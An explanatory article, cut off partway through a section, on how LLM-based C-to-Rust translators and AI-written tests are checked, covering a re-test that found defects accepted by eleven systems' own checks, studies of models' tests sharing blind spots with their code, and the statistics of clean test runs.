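A translation into another programming language is supposed to preserve a program's behavior, so the original program gives the right output for almost any input. A tester who has both versions needs only a source of inputs and a harness that compares the results. The original is an imperfect reference for checking a bug fix, because a fix has to change what the program does.

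Developers want to translate C into Rust because Rust's compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory, unless it is marked `unsafe`. DARPA funds a programme, TRACTOR, to automate the translation. Rule-based translators such as C2Rust already exist, but their output is hard to read and mostly `unsafe`. AI models write more natural Rust, but they sometimes change what the program does, and a compiler can't detect a wrong formula in otherwise valid code.

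### Defects in all eleven systems

Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 systems that use AI models to translate C into Rust. Each system checks its translations automatically, and its developers report how many pass. In 25 of the systems, the model revises its Rust after the check has run it on test inputs, but only six of those teams reported results on held-out inputs. Only Heimdall's developers had tried their check on translations known to be wrong.

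Hassnain re-tested the eleven systems whose teams had released both the original C and their Rust in a form that others could run, and found defective translations from every one. There were 160 defects in 126 translations, counting each faulty mechanism in the Rust once, however many inputs triggered it. Of these, 93 caused wrong output or a crash on ordinary inputs, and another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs.

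The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations, including 56 that failed on ordinary inputs. For 81 of the 86, the released check had never compared the translation with the original C program on an input that exposes the defect.

| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective but accepted by the system's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 |
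| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 |

The other three systems, Syzygy, PtrTrans and RustAssure, each had one defective translation, for which no verdict had been released. VERT and ACTOR account for 74 of the 86 accepted translations, so the total depends mainly on them. Several of the systems used models from 2023 and 2024, so the defect rates are weak evidence about current models, but a faulty check would accept wrong code from any model.

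### Inputs and comparisons

Fixed scripts generated all but three of the inputs in the re-test, without an AI model. For functions that take integers, the scripts used the ends of the range, powers of two and their neighbours, and some values in between. They ran command-line programs with single options and pairs of options, on files including an empty one, a binary one and a large one. They tested libraries with fixed sequences of function calls.

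The harness compared return values, printed output, error messages, files written and exit codes (the numbers programs return to the operating system when they end, with 0 meaning success). A difference only in error messages did not count as a defect, and Hassnain never compared an output more strictly than the system's own check did.

Build settings can also affect the comparison, because Rust normally stops a program on integer overflow in a debug build but lets the number wrap around in a release build. Hassnain therefore reran 88 crashes and wrong integer results in the other kind of build, and 86 still differed from the C.

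### Excluding undefined behaviour

The C program supplies the right answer only where its own behaviour is defined. Hassnain therefore counted a divergence only if the C program met three conditions on the input in question:

1. It ran without a report from AddressSanitizer or UBSan, whether GCC or Clang had compiled it.
2. It gave the same result at three optimization levels. This can expose a program that reads memory before giving it a value, which AddressSanitizer doesn't detect, because the leftover contents often change with the optimization level.
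3. It gave the same result whether the type `char` was signed or unsigned. C leaves this choice to the compiler. A byte with the value 233 becomes −23 if `char` is signed, and a Rust translation can match only one of the two.

An input did not count if any of these runs failed or timed out. The third condition ruled out a fault in a text-decoding library that RustAssure's developers had listed as a bug. The rule did not exclude one C program that read old data left on the stack, because the sanitizers missed it, and Hassnain had to exclude that case by hand.

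Of 180 candidate defects, 12 were excluded because the C had undefined behaviour or the input broke a stated precondition. Three more were excluded under narrower rules that Hassnain added after seeing the cases. Adding rules at that stage can bias a result, but these affected few cases and lowered the defect count.

The TRACTOR programme judges a translation against the compiled C program, even where the C program's behaviour is undefined, provided that the C program always gives the same output (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026, *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*). However, the test harness skips any test marked as involving undefined behaviour, so the automatic scores don't cover it. Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change in behaviour the worst outcome, but note that a translation gains less safety if it preserves undefined behaviour. They don't settle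 whether the translation should stop with an error instead.

Matching the C program also isn't the same as being correct. In 12 of the 160 defects, the Rust followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output that the C did not match. One of His2Trans's libraries counts as defective even though it is right in a case where the C is wrong.

Hassnain used Claude Opus 5.5 to group the divergences and classify the defects. In a blind check of 12 cases, Hassnain agreed with the model on the cause of all nine defects but disagreed on whether two cases should count. There is good evidence that the defects exist, since each has an input that reproduces it and a cause confirmed in the Rust code, but the exact totals are less certain.

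### VERT's unreachable assertion

VERT first translates the C program into Rust mechanically, by way of the low-level format WebAssembly. The result is almost unreadable but should behave like the C, so it can serve as the reference for a readable version written by an AI model. The testing tool bolero is meant to compare the two Rust versions on random inputs. Kani, a bounded model checker like ESBMC, then tries to show that no input within its limits makes them differ. Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024) reported that VERT raised the share of Claude 2's translations that passed random testing from 31% to 54%, and the share that passed bounded checking from 1% to 42%.

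Hassnain found 48 defective functions among the 305 tested. VERT's records mark all 48 as having passed bolero and 21 as having also passed Kani. One of the 21 should compute the hexagonal number n(2n − 1), but the Rust adds up the first n odd numbers, which gives n²:

| n | C result | Rust result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 12 | 276 | 144 |

The released Kani harness first runs the AI-written function on the fixed value 12. It then chooses an input of 0 or 1 for the reference copy. As a result, Kani can never reach the assertion that should compare the two outputs. A model checker reports a failure only if it finds a way to violate an assertion, so an assertion it can't reach counts as passed. None of VERT's 90 recorded passes from bounded checking reached the comparison.

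For the hexagonal numbers, the harness would have needed a wider range of inputs as well as a reachable assertion, because the two functions agree on 0 and 1. A single comparison at 12 would have exposed the fault.

The released bolero command only replays saved inputs, so it does not search for new ones either. Only 2 of the 506 benchmark programs come with saved inputs. VERT's records don't show whether its developers used this command for their published results, so the developers may have fuzzed the translations properly. Hassnain fuzzed 36 of the defective functions for 30 seconds each. The harness reported a failure for 24, but only six of these reports were real divergences on inputs for which the C code's behavior is defined. Proper fuzzing would have rejected many of the wrong translations, though often for a reason unrelated to the defect.

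Heimdall's developers tried their check on a translation they knew was wrong. Doing the same here would have revealed the problem. If a harness accepts a function that returns 7 for every input, it isn't comparing anything.

### Checks that read only part of the result

SACTOR connects the translated Rust to the original C program and runs the program's end-to-end tests. *LLM-Driven Multi-Step Translation from C to Rust Using Static Analysis* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats a translated function as verified if all the tests pass. The translation of one released program, Holdem-Odds, contains a placeholder function that returns "true" for every playing card. SACTOR's own test detected this and printed a failure message, but the test program still ended with exit code 0. SACTOR read only the exit code, so it accepted the translation. The other four defective translations it accepted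 fail only on inputs that its tests don't run.

*C2SaferRust* (Nitin, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) starts with C2Rust's mechanical translation and has a model rewrite it in small pieces. It keeps each rewritten piece if the program still compiles and passes its tests. The paper reports that the finished versions of seven standard command-line tools pass all their tests.

One of the tools is `tail`, which prints the end of a file. The command `tail -n 3` should print the last three lines, and `tail -c 3` the last three bytes. The original program stores this choice in a variable named `count_lines`, which the rest of the program reads. The AI-written Rust version stores it in a new local variable instead, so the program still counts lines. If a file has the lines "one", "two", "three" and "four", the C version of `tail -c 3` prints "ur" and a line break, while the Rust version prints the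 last three lines.

C2SaferRust logged this rewrite as passing, but when Hassnain reran the 27 tests on the released tools, two failed, one because of this defect. The tests could therefore detect the defect, and the developers may have released a different version from the one they tested.

The translated version of another tool, `head`, loses 4,095 bytes of a test's own input file. The test still passes because it sends the output to `/dev/full`, a Linux device that behaves like a full disk, and checks only whether `head` reports the error, which it does.

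RustMap's check had a similar weakness. RustMap's translation of the compression program bzip2 puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file, so the ordinary bzip2 cannot open the result. The check first ran each file through a recovery tool for damaged archives, then decompressed what the tool had salvaged.

### A million inputs, none of them empty

*Syzygy* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2024) translated Zopfli, a compression library with about 3,000 lines of C, into Rust and tested the translation on a million random texts. The texts ranged from 10 to 10 million characters, totaled more than 20 gigabytes, and exercised 95% of the lines and 83% of the branches in the C code. The tests exposed a crash, and after a model fixed it, every test passed.

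The defect appears on an input with no characters at all. In outline, the C program compresses data with a loop like this:

```c
do {
    write_next_block();
} while (data_is_left());
```

A `do` loop runs once before it checks its condition, so the C program writes a final block even when the input is empty. A decompressor needs that block to recognise the end of the data, but the Rust version writes nothing for empty input.

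More texts from the same generator could not have exposed this defect. The coverage figures did not reveal it either, probably because an empty input runs much the same lines as a short one. Hypothesis, however, favours simple inputs, and the empty string crashed the run-length encoder in its tutorial. Shetty's team also compared how well the two programs compressed each text, not the compressed data, so an incorrect file of the same size could have passed.

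### Two comparisons that worked

FLOURINE checks a translation with a fuzzer that runs the same inputs through it and the original program. The two versions may store the same data differently, so the fuzzer converts it to JSON, a text format both can read. It then compares the return values and any other data the function could have changed. Eniser, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Translating Real-World Code with LLMs*, accept a translation if five minutes of fuzzing find no difference.

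Hassnain found six defective FLOURINE files, all of which the fuzzer had rejected. FLOURINE's developers had apparently released the model's first attempt at each one instead of the version that later passed. The same had happened with 20 of the 286 files tested.

One of the six should pack four bytes into a 32-bit number. The C code shifts three of the bytes left by 8, 16 and 24 places and combines all four. The Rust code tries to shift each byte while it is still stored in 8 bits, using an operation that leaves the byte unchanged for these shift amounts, and then adds the bytes together. Almost any input exposes this fault. For example, given 24, 211, 56 and 46, the C returns 775,475,992 and the Rust returns 337.

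FLOURINE's fuzzer can also reject correct code. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) reports that only 10 of 31 compilable functions passed it, and attributes the low number to crashes in the fuzzer itself. RustAssure's own method, which analyses all possible inputs symbolically, found 25 of the 31 equivalent to the C. If that is right, the fuzzer rejected at least 15 correct translations.

ACTOR gives a coding agent a whole C project to translate, then has it test the Rust against the C and fix any differences. Its developers score the result on hidden tests from TRACTOR. Hassnain replayed 1,129 of the recorded test inputs through the re-test harness. The comparison was sound, but the inputs were so narrow that it found defects only in translations those tests had already rejected.

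Of the 26 defective translations that passed the hidden tests, 14 differ from the C only in how they read numbers. C's standard functions for reading an integer skip the space in " 12" and read "3.14" as 3, while Rust's usual function rejects both. Another nine crash if the input is missing a word or isn't valid UTF-8. Such inputs are rare in normal use, but a program that handles files from strangers will receive them.

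Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Agentic C to Rust translation*, also measured what ACTOR gained by testing against the C. That step raised the number of cases that passed the hidden tests from 230 to 325, out of 338. But 92 of the 95 extra passes came from the 128 cases that are configurations of one program, the digital signature scheme SPHINCS+. On the other 210 cases, passes rose only from 194 to 197. The rule-based translator C2Rust passed 204 of those 210, though most of the Rust it produced was unsafe.

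### How strong the re-test was

To measure how many faults the re-test itself would miss, Hassnain carried out a mutation analysis on translations that agreed with the C, with planted bugs such as a changed operator or a constant that was off by one. The share that the harnesses caught varied widely:

| System | Planted bugs caught |
|---|---|
| PtrTrans | 91% |
| FLOURINE, functions on integers | 88% |
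| VERT, functions on integers | At least 78% |
| AdaTrans | At least 75% |
| SACTOR | At most 63% |
| VERT, functions on arrays and decimals | At least 60% |
| His2Trans | 53% |
| ACTOR | At least 42% |
| C2SaferRust | 20% |

C2SaferRust's low score comes largely from code that the inputs never reached. Some planted bugs are harmless because they don't change what a program does. Of the 935 undetected C2SaferRust bugs that Hassnain could not show to be harmless, 619 were in code that never ran.

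These rates determine how much a clean result is worth. Suppose that half of a system's translations contain one defect, and that real defects are as easy to find as planted ones. If a harness that catches 91% finds nothing, the chance that the translation is defective falls from 50% to

0.09 / (0.09 + 1) ≈ 8%

With a harness that catches 20% of defects, the chance of a defect falls only from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%. The re-test is therefore very weak evidence that the one C2SaferRust tool in which it found no defect is correct. It found nine defects in the other three tools, and a harness this weak probably missed more.

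The systems also can't be ranked by the number of defects found, because a system with fewer may have better translations or may have been tested with a weaker harness. Planted bugs are only a rough guide to real ones. Changing an operator produces a bug like the fault in the hexagonal numbers, but unlike the fault in a translation that reads " 12" differently from the original C.

### Searching for disagreements during translation

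A translation system can also look for disagreements while it is still working on the Rust. ACToR, a different system from ACTOR despite the name, does this with two AI agents. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*, describe the following loop:

1. The translator agent writes a Rust version that passes 15 initial tests.
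2. The discriminator agent reads both programs and builds a fuzzer suited to that program's inputs. It looks for inputs on which the two versions disagree and submits three as tests.
3. The system accepts a test only if it runs successfully on the C and reveals a real difference.
4. The translator revises the Rust to pass all the tests so far, without using unsafe code.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat ten times.

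Held-out tests support the method, at least on small programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first translations of six C programs, each about 400 lines long, passed 89.2% of the hand-written tests that the agents never saw. After ten rounds of the loop, they passed 98.2%, a five-sixths drop in failures. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 passed 94.7% without the loop. That 3.5-point gap is fairly small for six programs, and three repeats of the loop averaged 97.0%.

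Li and colleagues compared ACToR with a similar pair of agents on 57 system utilities. The other pair chose new tests to cover more lines of C. ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the other pair's tests, while the other pair's translations passed 58.4% of ACToR's tests. This gap exaggerates the difference between the translations, because ACToR deliberately picks tests that are hard to pass. A comparison with Opus 4.6 is fairer, since both sets of translations were run on the same tests and neither model had seen them. ACToR did better on 32 programs, worse on three and equally well on 22.

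When Li and colleagues removed the custom fuzzer, the pass rate on tests from competing versions fell only from 73% to 71%. Most of the gain must have come from an agent looking for disagreements by reading the code and trying inputs by hand.

ACToR can also repair another system's output. Seven of C2SaferRust's translated programs passed 76.3% of a held-out test suite before ACToR worked on them and 92.9% afterward. But ACToR only handles command-line programs that behave the same way on every run, and it can't yet translate libraries. It was not among the eleven systems that Hassnain re-tested.

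Showing a model the inputs on which its translation failed did not always help. Eniser and colleagues, using 2024 models, got better results by discarding a failed translation and starting again than by asking for a repair. ACToR's results suggest that newer models make better use of failing inputs.

TRAIL applies the same idea to general lessons about translation, such as how to turn a C pointer and a length into a Rust list. One agent writes small C programs designed to break each lesson, and another revises the lesson when it fails. *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15.9% relative improvement in correct behaviour over the best earlier AI method tested. But TRAIL doesn't search for faults in the finished program this way, so it may still miss a mistake that appears in only one translation.

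Larger programs leave more room for a translation to differ from the original in ways no test has covered. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) used teams of agents to translate six programming-language interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each. The agents worked on each interpreter for 28 to 90 hours, adding one group of language features at a time and testing the result before moving on. All six translations passed every test the agents had been given, but they passed between 62% and 92% of separate tests the agents had never seen.

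## When one model writes both the code and the tests

A translated program can be tested against the original, but a newly written program usually has no such reference. The model that wrote it often writes its tests too, and may make the same mistake in both, so that the test passes even though the code is wrong.

Code and tests written by the same model can share a blind spot because the model copies a fault from the code into the tests or misreads the task both times. The HumanEval solution for check_dict_case, for example, wrongly returns True for a dictionary with the keys A, B and a, because its loop stops too early. A model that writes tests with this code in view may follow the loop and record True as the expected output. Misreading can cause a shared error even if the model doesn't see the code when it writes the tests. The same task says that an empty dictionary must give False,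 which is easy to overlook because an empty dictionary has no key of the wrong case. A model that overlooks this may write a program that returns True and later, in a separate session, a test that expects True.

Hiding the code from the test writer prevents copying but does nothing about misreading, so it matters how common each of them is.

### Tests written after the faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) at the University of Luxembourg measured how much worse a model's tests are when it has seen faulty code, in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta on tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 harder tasks that use common Python libraries.

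Each model wrote ten solutions per task. The researchers kept only programs that ran normally but gave a wrong output, and dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. If several were left for a task, they took the one that failed the fewest tests. The faults were therefore fairly hard to find.

The models then wrote tests for these programs. They could repair tests that didn't compile but got no other feedback. In one arrangement, the model started a fresh session and saw only the task description. In another, which imitates ordinary work with a coding assistant, the model wrote the tests in a conversation where the researchers had inserted the faulty program as its own earlier answer, so both arrangements tested identical programs.

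Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. The paper gives such differences as plain percentages, but they must be percentage points, because the drop here is 11 points, close to the paper's average of 11.7, while the relative drop is 44%.

In a further arrangement, the model wrote its tests in a fresh session but received the faulty code along with the description. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost compared with the description alone:

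| Model | Fresh session, description and code | Same conversation as the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |

All ten losses are statistically significant. The two columns are similar, so a fresh session evidently helps only if it leaves out the code. Models given the code without a description did about as badly as those given both, which suggests that they made little use of the description when they also had the code. On MBPP, tests written from three deliberately vague versions of the description found 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code.

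The study covers only faulty programs, so it doesn't show how much seeing correct code helps a model write tests. It may help. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked models for test inputs for 200 programming-contest problems and took the expected outputs from the official solutions. When the models also saw a correct human solution, their inputs exposed wrong programs much more reliably, especially on the hardest problems. But someone testing a new program doesn't yet know whether its code is correct.

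### Triggering a fault without detecting it

Konstantinou and colleagues distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs on its input. It detects the fault only if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference. For check_dict_case, three possible tests compare like this:

| Keys | Expected output in the test | Faulty program returns | Reference returns | Result |
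|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | True | True | True | Fault not triggered |
| A, B, a | True | True | False | Triggered but not detected |
| A, B, a | False | True | False | Detected |

The test in the middle row has an input that triggers the fault, but its expected output matches the faulty code's output. This seems to have happened often. Tests written from the description alone had the highest detection rates, but in many cases the lowest triggering rates. Tests written with the code in view triggered the faults at least as often, so they probably detected fewer because their expected outputs were wrong. The researchers did not examine the expected outputs directly.

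Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, can't reveal this problem. Tests written from the description covered 95.7% to 99.2% of the lines, depending on the model, and tests written in the same conversation as the code covered 95.2% to 98.8%. Six small dictionaries run every line of check_dict_case: an empty one and five with the keys 1; a; Name; A and B; and A and a. The faulty program handles all six correctly. Adding a test with the keys A, B and a leaves the coverage at 100%, whether the test expects True or False.

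Writing more tests didn't help either. The 7,789 tests that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote with one method found fewer faults than the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone.

That method was one of three that added reasoning steps while still showing the model the code. The model summarised the code before testing it, reasoned step by step about what to test, or questioned its finished tests and corrected them. On average, the fault detection rate with each method was 13 to 16 points lower than with the description alone. A plausible reason is that a model that reasons carefully about a faulty program accurately predicts its faulty output.

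These are mostly small, cheap models, but stronger ones also write tests that miss their own errors. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 requests based on the histories of 140 Python projects. They checked each change with the developers' own tests, which the agents never saw. The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of all submissions, 8.6% failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.3% of those submitted after a passing test run.

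In a separate experiment, the same ten models reviewed finished changes and could write tests for them. Each wrong change was paired with a correct one by the same author. Depending on the reviewer, the tests rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs. Every reviewer saw the code, so the experiment can't show how much of this low rate came from tests that copied the code's behavior.

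### Separate programmers, same mistakes

The idea that people or models can repeat a mistake without seeing each other's work goes back to an experiment with human programmers. Engineers had proposed making critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. The vote protects against errors only if the programs seldom fail on the same inputs.

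For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

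Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On some inputs, eight failed at once. Although the students had worked separately, some of them had made the same mistake on the same difficult case.

### The cost of correlated errors

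A small calculation shows how much this weakens a test. Suppose that a model's program is wrong on 20% of tasks and that its test is wrong on 20% of tasks too. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

or 4% of tasks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always occur together, both are wrong on

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

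or 12% of tasks. For 100 tasks, the full picture is:

| Program and test | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Program wrong, test right | 16 | 8 |
| Program right, test wrong | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |

In both columns, 20 programs are wrong. Independent tests are correct for 16 of them, and correlated tests for only 8. Correlation also halves the number of correct programs that a wrong test might reject, so the tests will seem to work better. If every wrong test for a wrong program agrees with that program, moving from independent to correlated tests raises the number of programs that pass from 68 to 84, and the share of passing programs that are wrong from 6% to 14%.

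That last assumption is the worst case. A program and a test can also be wrong in different ways, in which case the test fails and somebody looks into it.

### Do models repeat their own misreadings?

Some of the evidence suggests that AI-written solutions tend to fail in the same ways. Zhang and colleagues recorded which official tests each wrong solution passed and failed, and scored how similar the patterns were. Most pairs of AI solutions scored above 0.8, where 1 means identical patterns. Solutions from the same model were even more alike, while human solutions failed in much more varied ways.

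The same researchers ran models' solutions on tests the models had written. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions passed up to 40% more often than on the official tests. When the model only wrote code to generate the inputs, and the official solutions supplied the expected outputs, the increase was at most 5%. The gap could be explained by wrong expected outputs that matched the model's own wrong answers. But a model that has to work out every output itself may also choose simpler inputs, which would raise the pass rate too. The models in this study, such as DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B, are well behind current ones.

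Cuadron and Gupta found signs of the same tendency in newer models. Three GPT models that reviewed other models' code strictly accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong changes, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong changes. They also rejected far fewer of their own correct changes, so they were more lenient towards their own work rather than better at judging it. Most of the other reviewers accepted nearly everything and showed a smaller difference or none.

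Different models also tend to fail in the same places. When two models both failed somewhere in a sequence of 20 requests, their first failures came at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. This doesn't prove that they made the same mistake, because some requests are harder than others and some hidden tests were stricter than the description.

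#### Evidence from software updates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, compared a model's own tests with other models' tests directly. They studied programs that need repair after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite, where a careless repair often runs without an error but returns a wrong result. Four models chose repairs from a menu of code fragments. Each model also read the release note and wrote test inputs, and the researchers applied every model's inputs to every model's wrong repairs. On the 21 tasks for which all four had written usable inputs, these shares of the wrong repairs passed:

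| Inputs written by | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | Qwen3.6-35B's repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0% | 15.7% | 12.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0% | 25.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 40.0% | 15.7% | 21.4% | 23.4% |

On average, a model's own test inputs failed to expose 16.1% of its wrong repairs, compared with 18.7% for another model's inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that a test writer's capability may matter more than its independence, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they made the comparison after seeing the other results.

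The averages combine two models that caught their own errors better than any other model did with two that caught theirs worse than any other model did. GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest of the four, has a large effect on the result. Without it, a model's own inputs missed 21.5% of its wrong repairs, compared with 15.6% for the others' inputs. With so few tasks, the table is weak evidence in either direction.

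Another limitation is that the comparison tests whether a model overlooks the inputs that would expose its own errors, but not whether it would have predicted the wrong output for them. The expected outputs came from the old program running on the old software, so they could not reflect a model's misreading.

In a later experiment, three of the models wrote complete programs and, in the same answer, tests with predicted outputs. GPT-5.6-luna wrote 23 wrong programs that ran normally, and 15 of them passed both a typical input and the model's own tests. For the two weaker models, 9 of 43 and 10 of 65 such programs passed both, but their tests also rejected 65% and 49% of their correct programs, compared with 13% for GPT-5.6-luna. The strongest model's tests usually agreed with its program, whether the program was right or wrong. This fits the calculation for correlated errors, though the 23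 programs come from only a few tasks. A model that writes both in one answer can also copy the program's mistakes into the tests, so the agreement may not come only from misreading the task.

#### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests written without sight of any code can be wrong in ways that have nothing to do with a shared blind spot. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the description of a request alone. They ran each suite on the developers' correct program and, where the model had produced one, on the model's own wrong program for the same request:

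| Model | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed the wrong program | Projects with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% | 10 |

The rates for wrong programs are very uncertain because they rest on only 7 to 20 projects per model. The true rate for GPT-5.6, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 78%. The rates for the correct program are more certain, but they are poor. The suites reject it about half the time or more, so a rejection is weak evidence that another program is wrong. Such a suite could even do harm if an agent keeps revising correct code until the code passes.

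### Comparing several programs from one model

If a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, comparing the attempts can expose them without a test suite or reference. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2026) defines a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two programs it writes separately give different outputs on a random input. The model's error is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output.

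When two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the two separate probabilities, so

incoherence ≤ 2 × error

and half the incoherence is a minimum for the error. Suppose that the table of correlated errors describes 100 inputs to two programs, with the second program in place of the test. With independent errors, exactly one program is wrong on 32 inputs, so the error must be at least 16%. With a correlation of 0.5, exactly one is wrong on 16 inputs, and the minimum drops to 8%. The true error is 20% both times. The more the programs' errors coincide, the less the comparison reveals.

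The inequality also assumes that each input has only one correct output. If a task allows several, two correct programs may disagree and cause a false alarm.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 and earlier on HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and a fuzzer supplied 1,000 inputs. Among the tasks where at least one wrong output appeared, the programs disagreed on 66% in HumanEval and 69% in MBPP. So disagreement revealed about two thirds of the faulty tasks, though it took ten programs to do so. For GPT-4o, the share depended on the number of programs as follows:

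| Programs per task | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Adding inputs helped much less than making the programs more varied. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 increased GPT-4o's share on MBPP only from 68% to 74%. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 to make the programs more varied increased the share from 54% to 81%.

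Agreement among the programs did not guarantee correct outputs. On MBPP tasks where no disagreement appeared, an average of 19% of the outputs were still wrong, compared with 30% over all tasks. On HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%. Most of these wrong outputs are probably errors that all ten programs shared, but some may come from faulty reference solutions, which HumanEval is known to contain.

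### What reduces shared blind spots

The simplest remedy is to have the model write the tests in a fresh session from the description alone. Konstantinou and colleagues call this a test-driven workflow, but in their study the benefit came from hiding the code from the model; the order itself made no difference. The gain of about 11 points is well supported for small programs and appeared in all five models, but the tests still missed about three quarters of the faults. The study doesn't cover agents that write the tests first and then fit the code to them, where a wrong test could lead to wrong code.

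There is weaker evidence for having a different model write the tests. Zhang and colleagues found that test inputs pooled from several models exposed more wrong programs than one model's inputs, perhaps partly because there were more of them. For property-based tests, Holloway and colleagues' round robin suggested that it made little difference whether a model judged its own code. Chen and colleagues' results favour using the strongest available test writer, even if it also wrote the code. They also cite a study of twelve models in which programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent, so a second model is only partly independent of the first.

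As Tanaka and colleagues' comparison suggested, a model makes fewer mistakes when it writes properties, because it doesn't have to work out the output for each input. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) describes a system built on this idea, Property-Generated Solver, in which one agent writes the program and another tests it:

1. The first agent writes a program from the task description.
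2. The second agent derives properties from the description and turns them into code that checks them.
3. The system tries these checks on the task's public example tests, to filter out properties that contradict the examples.
4. The second agent inserts the remaining checks into the program and runs it.
5. If a check fails, the second agent sends the first a short report with the violated property, and the first revises the program.

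The properties come from the description, which guards against copying. The public examples catch a misreading only if one of them contradicts it. For instance, if no example contains an empty dictionary, a property that mistakenly requires True for one will pass the filter. He, Chen and colleagues' two-agent system works this way and solved more tasks than methods based on example tests. But that comparison covers the whole system, including its shorter reports, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the properties.

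An outside reference has the strongest support, because it doesn't depend on the model's reading of the task. In the experiment with complete programs, Chen and colleagues added one input, written from the release note, and took the expected output from the old program. The share of wrong programs that passed fell from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b and from 65.3% to 11.3% for Qwen3.6-35B, and no correct program failed. For GPT-5.6-luna, the share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. That model made few errors, but they were harder to expose with one input.

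The model doesn't need to see the reference to benefit from it. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, and gave them one chance to repair the code after each failed request, the average share of 20-request sequences completed rose from 51% to 59%. For two of the models, they also repeated this message after every failed repair, and three rounds of it achieved about as much as naming the failing tests once.

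## What a run that finds nothing shows

A clean run, in which no test fails, can come from a program without faults, but also from a harness that never checks the results. How much a clean run shows depends on the number of inputs, how the generator chose them and whether the oracle could have detected a fault. If the inputs are random and independent, a limit on the failure rate can be calculated from the number of tests.

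### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs that a generator produces. A single random test then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability

(1 − p)^n

If p is 3/n, the chance of a clean run is about e^−3, or 5%, and if p is higher, the chance is even lower. After n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The probability that the program's failure rate is below this limit may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely faults were before the test.

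The C compiler CCC, once Regehr had repaired it, passed about 200,000 Csmith programs. The limit is

3 / 200,000 = 1.5 in 100,000

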